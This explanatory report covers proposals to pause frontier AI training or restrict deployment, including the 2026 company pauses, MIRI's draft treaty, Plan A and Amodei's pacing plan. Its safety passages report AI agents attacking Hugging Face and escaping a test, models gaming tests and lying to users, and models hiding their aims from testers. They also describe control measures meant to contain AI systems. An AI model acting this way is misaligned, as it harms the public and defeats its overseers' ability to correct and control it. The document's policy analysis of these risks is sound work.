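# Pausing Frontier AI Training and Restricting AI Deployment After a Social Shock

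## What is paused, what is restricted, and what counts as a social shock

A training pause is a temporary stop to the training runs that would produce more capable frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Existing models stay in use. A deployment restriction limits who may use an existing model or for what purposes, or bars the developer from offering it at all. Both were put into practice in 2026, when the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training and a US government order took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days.

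Much of the argument is about what should happen after a social shock, an abrupt and widely felt harm or disruption that changes what the public and governments will accept. A serious AI incident or a jump in unemployment could be one. Whether a pause is a sensible response depends on the shock and on which stage of model development the pause stops.

### How developers make and sell a frontier model

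Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which the developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until it predicts that data well. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It is also the easiest stage to limit with a numerical rule, because training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run, can be counted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, study a ceiling on pre-training compute for this reason. They acknowledge that the ceiling is a proxy and that a rule about safety itself would be better, but they say the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write one. They add that agreements may later have to cover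 post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, and inference, the running of a finished model.

Reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a faulty program, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. A developer can do this repeatedly on the same pre-trained base. Capability can therefore keep rising for some time without new pre-training, even if large pre-training runs are banned.

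Next, the developer's own staff use the model, often before any customer has seen it. They use it to write code and, increasingly, to do research on its successor. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance.

Release comes last and takes three main forms. The developer can offer the model through an app, let customers' software send requests to it through a programming interface (API), or publish its parameters as an open-weight model. With an app or API, the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can cut off access in an afternoon. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall those copies.

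A stop can apply at any of these points, and a good deal carries on each time.

| Where the stop applies | What ends for the time being | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Work on the next base model | Sales of current models, reinforcement learning on existing bases, small experiments |
| Reinforcement learning | New skills for an existing base | Sales, internal use, pre-training of the next base |
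| Internal use | Staff work with a new model, including research on its successor | Sales of older models, safety testing, other training |
| App or API release | Customers' access to one model | Internal use and all training |
| Open-weight release | Publication of further models | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

Anthropic introduced pauses or restrictions at three of these points at once in late November 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January without changing the availability of its current models. *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* (Sambad English) reports that it also postponed the general release of some advanced models and, separately, limited internal use of one model during testing. Smaller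 research projects continued, and chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged that they would recover some of the lost time.

Governments could intervene at the same points. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the legislation that Amodei proposes would let regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. This would give them much more control over a company's internal work than a rule about products would.

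### Four measures that people run together

A **training pause** temporarily stops the training of AI models. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic suspended training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents with its agents. Any pause needs an exit condition, which must be met before the pause ends. It may also have a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts it, such as a test result or an unemployment rate.

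**Pacing** means deliberately advancing capability more slowly than is technically possible, without a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says he does not mean a halt to training or technical progress. As one form of pacing, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei would like the law to begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

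The line between pausing and pacing is blurry. Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run is effectively a training pause for the weeks it lasts, but Amodei counts it as pacing because he means to resume soon and the rest of the company's work continues. The choice of word is also partly about public relations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described "pacing" as the blander term that the frontier companies had settled on, and observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

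The US order against the two Anthropic models is the bluntest kind of **deployment restriction**. Milder restrictions are common, and developers often impose them on themselves, for instance by giving a new model to a few partners first.

A **permanent ban** has no exit condition. Many countries ban human cloning on these terms. Clear examples are hard to find in AI. The best-known candidate, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), is an indefinite ban with demanding exit conditions. It has more than 134,000 signatories and calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

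Each measure can exist without the others. A company can stop training and keep selling, as Anthropic did in November. It can also lose the right to sell a model and keep training the successor. A waiting period on internal research affects neither the next large training run nor customers. A government could permanently ban superintelligence and still allow every training run that fell short of it.

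Even careful writers confuse pausing training with restricting deployment. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Gans quotes the 2023 open letter's demand for a halt to *training*, then describes it as a call for a pause on AI *adoption*. In the first of his model's two periods, a planner chooses how widely society uses AI, and only that use can reveal whether AI is harmful. If society can back out later, full use at once may be the best choice even for a moderately pessimistic planner, because it shows soonest whether AI is harmful. This is a serious argument against restricting deployment, but it has little bearing on a training pause because the technology in the model never becomes more capable. Nine days after the letter, its organizers ruled out Gans's reading in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's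 Open Letter* (2023), which says the pause does not extend to systems already on the market.

### Three kinds of shock, and what each calls for

A social shock is defined by how it changes what people will accept, and the size of the damage is only a rough guide to that. The first kind is a **security or loss-of-control incident**. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents running in a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei acknowledges that the attack injured no one and did minimal economic damage, but he gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is AI's growing role in building its successors. The attack clearly changed what AI developers would accept, but it is less clear whether it changed what the wider public would accept, so it is a borderline case.

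People usually respond to an incident of this kind by calling for a training pause or for pacing, because they fear what the next model could do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm (one whose aims depart from its makers' in the same way) could take over much of the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If his forecast is right, delaying the more capable model would be very valuable. If criminals are instead doing harm with a model already on sale, a training pause would not stop them from using it, so the natural response is to restrict its deployment.

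**Sudden job loss** usually brings calls to limit deployment. A training pause does little here because employers replace staff with models that are already available to rent. During a pause, those models stay available, other firms keep building software around them, and employers who were slow to adopt them catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that today's models could do half the work of a call center and that one call center in ten had so far used them that way. A pause would not stop the other nine from doing the same. Analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* made the same point from an investor's perspective, saying that a pause would slow the next models while current ones kept serving customers. One of them, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in the companies' growth.

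A pause would delay the automation of jobs that only future models could do and give legislators time. It might also discourage employers from cutting staff in anticipation of models that do not exist yet. But it would not help a worker who has just lost a job to an existing model.

The third kind, a **financial collapse**, fits neither measure well. If the value of AI companies fell abruptly and lenders pulled back, training would slow without any order, because developers depend on investors to fund data centers and chips. Governments would probably respond with the usual tools for a financial crisis, such as emergency lending, and argue over whom to rescue. A pause could make the collapse worse, and a restriction meant to answer a different shock could contribute to a collapse. On the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder,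 fell 11%, though one day's trading is thin evidence.

### From the 2023 letter to the debate of 2026

The modern argument began on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and liability for harm. It now has 31,810 signatures.

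The organizers suggested in their FAQs that the pause could cover training runs above some compute threshold, because compute is a good proxy for a model's power. They cited a precedent in biology, where scientists halted certain recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference set rules for resuming them. They also conceded that the institutions they wanted would take longer than six months to build, which leaves open what should happen after the pause.

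No such pause followed. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. Amodei, looking back in 2026, thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could barely act in the world, and in his view researchers could have learned too little from them about how a dangerous system might go wrong. This is partly persuasive, but the letter's proposals also included regulators and auditors, and governments could have started on those however limited the models were.

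The idea of pausing AI development returned in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow development or temporarily halt it if necessary. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Among the critics, the Internet Governance Project (2026) was troubled chiefly by what it saw as developers and national security agencies drawing closer together. Two days before Anthropic's post, President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies could examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before developers gave them to trusted partners. The Hugging Face attack and the companies' own pauses came later.

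By the end of November, the leading developers were proposing limits on themselves but still rejecting a stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the worry about rival states is a reason not to pause unilaterally, and asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

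That question separates two of the four views in the present debate. Some people want governments to halt frontier training by international agreement. Others, including Amodei, want a coordinated slowdown without a complete stop. A third group cares most about jobs and would slow deployment when they disappear. The fourth opposes any pause. Trump, for example, holds that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States must stay ahead of China.

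Four questions are disputed: whether shocks produce lasting restrictions or the alarm fades first, whether a government can in practice take a model off the market, whether anyone can verify and enforce a training pause against a party that wants to cheat, and how much pauses and restrictions cost AI firms and their investors.

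## The case for halting frontier training by international agreement

Supporters of an international halt want governments to stop the training of more capable frontier models everywhere at once, and to keep it stopped until someone can show that resuming is safe. They argue that AI systems much stronger than today's may escape human control, and that nobody can yet show they will not. They want the halt to be joint because they expect any company or country that stops alone to be overtaken.

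The idea's broadest support comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of that year, including researchers, public figures and ordinary citizens. They want no one to develop superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement does not specify what governments would have to forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) do this in a draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

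### Why halt, and why jointly

The worry about control starts with the fact that developers train a model's behavior instead of programming it line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why the model did something or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues add that models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and that they already exploit loopholes in tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A much more capable system with the wrong aims could permanently take power from humanity. It might do so deliberately, to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform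 humans at every task.

This evidence is limited because it comes from systems too weak to take over anything. A model that games a badly written coding test has found a shortcut, which is far from having a lasting goal that would give it reason to seize power. The survey adds opinions about an unprecedented event, and nobody can check how well calibrated they are. But the premise is only that stronger systems *may* escape control. The objection makes the 10% figure less certain without bringing it close to zero, and a far smaller figure would matter by the standards of other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

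One argument for a halt is that developers may be unable to show that stronger systems will stay under control. They cannot yet solve what looks like a much easier problem, stopping users from tricking current models into giving answers the models are supposed to refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives a deeper reason in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A model that can tell when it is being tested, and has aims its testers would not like, may hide those aims until it no longer needs to, in which case ordinary testing would miss the most important kind of failure.

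Critics reply that a halt would stop the work that could settle the matter. Amodei objected to the 2023 letter on these grounds, arguing that researchers can learn only so much about dangerous systems from harmless ones. A more ambitious version of the argument relies on human-level AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making an AI's aims match its makers'. Scher and colleagues answer that a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and that anyone relying on a stronger one must either trust it already or get honest work out of it without trusting it. That is a good reason to call the plan a gamble, but a long halt is also a gamble because it assumes that people working on frozen models would eventually find the answer. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could do it in a decade.

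The claim that whoever stops alone is overtaken is easier to quantify. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but could not restrain anyone else, a third country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are probably too pessimistic about short halts, because a follower learns a good deal from the leader and loses that help when the leader stops. In an illustrative calibration in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo now favors regulating in the United States first and then inviting China to match it. A year is ample time for a pause of a few weeks, but far too short for a halt meant to last decades.

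A long halt must therefore be joint to work, but governments may not agree to one. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so, and they are counting on leaders to change their minds once they understand that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. People who think such a deal is out of reach can accept all the earlier premises and still conclude that their own country should race, carefully, to build superintelligence first.

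A halt also raises a civil-liberties objection, because a state that tracks chips and monitors training runs and researchers could use those powers for other purposes. The MIRI researchers admit this but think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is several decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything.

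### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft, published in November 2025, would forbid its parties from developing or deploying superintelligence. Because nobody knows which training run would produce it, they would also have to refrain from anything that materially advances toward it. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form the first executive council, and other states would join over time. People could keep using existing models.

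The paper's central rule is a ceiling on training compute: "AI training runs above the Strict Threshold (i.e., 10²⁴ FLOP) are prohibited". Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10²² need neither. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, so the ceiling is below the compute used for models that anyone can already download. The paper sets the ceiling cautiously because a limit that is too high could be disastrous, and it describes all its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

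To back up the training ceiling, the agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work unsupervised but could not secretly train a model near the ceiling in a few months.

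The middle band allows useful specialized systems. A company could still train a model to read X-rays, for example, provided it used a monitored data center and methods from an approved list. Inspectors would check these runs for unfamiliar algorithms, because these would suggest forbidden research.

The research ban is the most controversial part of the draft, which says that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The draft includes the ban because a compute ceiling alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced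 the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A wholly different method might need so little computation that no ceiling on chips would prevent its use.

The parties to the agreement would prohibit research that leads toward more capable general systems or that would undermine verification, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work, so checking on them is conceivable. Deciding which research to prohibit is harder, because a technique that makes it cheaper to train an X-ray reader may well do the same for a general model, and the regulator would have to decide before anyone had tried it.

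Scher and colleagues propose that governments start with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to the full agreement as political will grows, which is how arms control has usually proceeded. This is politically sensible, but it is in tension with their own warnings about delay. In the meantime, chips spread and algorithms improve, so a ceiling that would be adequate today becomes too high.

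The halt would last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. The authors think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders can always shorten a long halt if the research goes well. They suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree on methods that work, controls on misuse are strong, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to do the development. They don't list public consent, which is one of the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. They acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets.

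### Plan A, which halts later

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a different agreement between the United States and China. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They let capability rise under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

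During the early 2030s, companies keep training stronger models, but they do so in data centers that both countries can audit, and they publish their research methods. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same rate. They mainly ban a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. This is a slowdown only compared with the pace expected otherwise, since the scenario has the economy growing by about 85% in a year by 2032–33.

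They stop at the top-expert level because they think systems there would be capable enough to help solve alignment but still weak enough to control. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the plan's safety case rests on control, meaning that operators keep the systems where they cannot escape even if they try. Guards search people entering and leaving for storage devices, data links are too slow to carry off a model's weights, and AI systems from rival companies monitor one another. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, but he thinks enormous numbers of systems only as good as the best humans could work safely on alignment. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve alignment in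 a few years.

Alexander's main argument against stopping sooner for the sake of safety is that agreements fall apart. He cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count lasted barely two years. A country could also hide a small share of its chips and, after a decade or more, use them to reach superintelligence in secret. Ordinary hardware keeps improving, which makes dangerous training easier to conceal. He therefore wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. He adds that a longer wait leaves people exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear weapons and other threats that good AI might reduce.

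The MIRI researchers propose halting early because they do not trust anyone to judge how far training can safely go. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so a compute ceiling that rises each year may at some point be too high. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to restrict running it as well as training new models, which requires much more intrusive inspection. A model that can automate AI research could also find algorithms that make the compute ceiling useless.

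The two camps disagree about whether the treaty or the controls on top-expert AI would fail first. The record on treaties is more mixed than Alexander's examples suggest. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has left. No party has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, although Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. Such treaties can stay in force for half a century while someone cheats, but a single successful violation could defeat a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

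There is no direct evidence on whether the controls would work, because nobody has yet had to contain AI systems that capable. The closest evidence is discouraging. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had not built anything like Plan A's guarded data centers, so the incident does not show that such precautions would fail. But the people running those data centers would have to contain systems far more capable than the ones that escaped, and do so for years.

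The plans also differ in which inputs to AI progress they restrict. Under Plan A, companies keep building data centers while regulators try to hold back new algorithms, on the theory that governments can destroy a data center but cannot uninvent an algorithm. If the deal collapsed, everyone would resume the race with far more computing power than before. To guard against this, Plan A would make each side able to destroy the other's new data centers, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that this could happen quickly enough. Tom Davidson would instead limit new computing power and let software improve, which Kokotajlo calls a reasonable alternative. The MIRI draft restricts both large training runs and research. However, it lets existing chips stay in use under supervision, and it acknowledges that this would let a country break out faster than if governments dismantled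 the industry.

Kokotajlo is less committed to his dates than the scenario suggests. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved in 2040, and he says he might advocate an immediate shutdown instead if that turned out to be more feasible and more stable. He estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows Plan A, and he and his co-authors give only a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen.

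### What would end a halt

A halt that governments mean to lift needs an exit condition, and they cannot write a good one without agreeing on why they stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a workshop paper from July, starts from this point. Suppose one government joins because it fears losing control of AI and another because it fears mass unemployment. If researchers solve alignment some years later, the halt will have served its purpose for the first government, but the danger will have grown for the second, because employers would want to buy systems that are both safe and capable.

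Scher and colleagues are motivated by loss of control, but they point out that a halt would also help with unemployment, misuse and international instability, so people who do not worry about alignment could support it too. This broadens the initial coalition but prolongs the eventual argument over when to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest that leaders might first want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power.

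Each purpose needs its own test. If the fear is loss of control, governments might require a capable model whose behavior researchers can fully explain, or one with mathematical guarantees. If it is misuse, they might require a model that paid testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. Finke shows that passing such a test can be misleading. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours on a protected system, and none of them broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. For unemployment, Finke suggests that each country publish contingency plans, which would at least confirm that the plans exist.

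Finke sorts the possible conditions into seven types and rates each on how accurately it tracks the real risk, how easily the parties can verify that it has been met, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and how good its precedents are.

| Condition for relaxing the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
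| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment. Progress in preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is also the one that nobody has a finished test for. A calendar date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and it lets developers plan when to have their chips ready.

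If a treaty contains no exit condition, the general law of treaties applies. The parties can end the treaty if all of them consent. A single party normally cannot leave unless the others meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A narrow exception covers a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks it might apply if a country outside the treaty came close to overtaking the members. Otherwise, one government that wants the halt to continue can hold all the others to it, and they can only wait or violate the treaty.

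Finke recommends imposing restrictions first and setting the conditions for lifting them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose these conditions. They would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest that a frontier data center has been built so far.

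This reverses the default in the MIRI draft, under which the halt continues until someone shows that ending it is safe. Under Finke's scheme, a government that wants to resume training need only reject every proposed condition and then decline the extension. A country that expected to win the race would have good reason to do so. But governments may be more willing to sign an agreement they know they can leave, and a five-year halt would be better than failing to agree on a permanent one.

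### What a shock would do

The MIRI draft has no trigger, and its argument for a halt does not depend on a shock. It calls for governments to act on an argument about the future, before any dangerous system exists. An accident serious enough to convince everyone might come from the kind of system the draft is meant to prevent. The draft is also meant to be ready for when world leaders take the problem seriously, and a shock could lead them to do so.

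In Plan A, much of the political will to act comes from shocks. Alexander describes several "Mythos moments", alarms named after an Anthropic model, that persuade the American government in the late 2020s that events are getting out of hand. He cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. However, in Kokotajlo's own war games, about 100 exercises mostly set a few months before AI automates its own research, players acting as heads of state often let matters run until some incident, such as an AI escaping from a data center, made them reverse course and cooperate on a shutdown. By then it was usually too late. In perhaps four of the games, the world ended up with a halt in force and a rogue AI loose on the internet. These are games, and the players knew what their hosts were worried about,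 but waiting for an alarm before agreeing to halt is clearly risky.

Shocks could also prolong a halt that has already begun. Finke would count incidents with existing models as a reason to keep the limits, and an absence of incidents as weak evidence that relaxing the limits is safe. The evidence is weak because good behavior by today's models is a poor guide to how the next ones will behave. An incident rule would also give anyone who wanted the halt to continue a motive to cause incidents. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

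Neither plan is well suited to a jump in unemployment. The MIRI draft would prevent further automation by stronger models but leave the current ones in use. Plan A would make the job losses much larger. It projects that only 8% of Americans will be in paid work by 2036–37, with people living comfortably on a citizens' dividend that starts at $25,000 a year. Plan A may be right that such a life would be good, but protecting jobs is not a reason to support it.

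## The case for a coordinated slowdown, and the pauses companies have made

Supporters of a coordinated slowdown share much of the fear behind proposals for an international halt, but they want developers to keep training models, partly so researchers can study the newest ones. They would limit capability gains to a pace that safety research can match.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, is the fullest statement of this view. Unusually, the people asking for the slowdown run the companies that would have to slow down, so they could start without anyone's permission. They took small steps in 2026, but argued that no company could slow down much on its own.

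### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided researchers spent it on alignment. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would also use the time for more careful operations, longer testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

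Amodei's first step is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company. A team from a group such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would get continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. This step would not slow development by itself, but he puts it first because a company can hardly rely on a rival's promise to slow down if no outsider can check whether the rival is keeping it.

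The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The obvious obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Because legislation is slow, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

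Third, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, protect models better against theft, and crack down on unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. It will be hard to ask Beijing for restraint while trying to keep China behind in AI. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

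In his second essay, in November, Amodei turned the first two steps into an outline for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, which would give the slowdown something close to an exit condition that the companies didn't write themselves.

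### What the employees asked for, and who endorsed what

About seven weeks before Amodei's first essay, staff at the leading AI companies published a one-sentence open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). The signatories want Washington to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). "Automated" means that AI systems do the research themselves.

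That headline overstates the request. The employees want someone to build the means to slow development if it ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. People who disagree about when to slow down can all sign that request. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it five days later. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival.

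The case for building the tools for a slowdown before they are needed is that companies and governments need time to learn how to cooperate. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that if they wait until they urgently need to slow down, they will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. OpenAI's official response was friendly but described the need as a future one, saying that the world may "at some point" have to pace AI development. The company said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

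Leaders of other AI companies expressed support for Amodei's more specific plan in September, but neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of it, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Musk, who leads the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep newly developed capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

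So the two leading rivals had both committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, the one step that requires no slowdown. Anthropic has at least begun to do this, and six METR researchers have had privileges similar to an employee's there since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi praises the commitment but thinks neither company has fully honored it, because both have trade secrets to protect and find real employee-like access expensive and annoying. Some secrecy is reasonable, but evaluators need to see a company's main research program to tell a rival whether that program has slowed.

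### Why a company that would slow with others will not slow alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory scenario in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose two AI companies share a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, each earns $50 billion. If one races while the other slows, the racer earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. Racing also makes an AI disaster more likely, which would cost each company $200 billion no matter who caused it. The probability of a disaster is 5% if both slow, 15% if one races and 20% if both race.

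Each company's payoff, in billions of dollars, is its earnings minus its expected loss from a disaster. When both slow, for example, each gets 50 − 0.05 × 200 = 40.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A: 40, B: 40 | A: −10, B: 50 |
| A races | A: 50, B: −10 | A: 10, B: 10 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (50 rather than 40) or races (10 rather than −10). The same is true for B, so both race and get 10 each, although they would have had 40 each if both had slowed. A company that slows alone loses $30 billion in sales to its rival and reduces the probability of disaster only from 20% to 15%, a safety benefit the rival shares equally.

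The companies' choices depend heavily on how much they fear a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost each of them $400 billion. If both slow, each gets 30, while racing against a slow rival brings only 20. A would therefore slow if it knew B was slowing. But if B races, A gets −40 by slowing and −30 by racing, so A still won't slow first.

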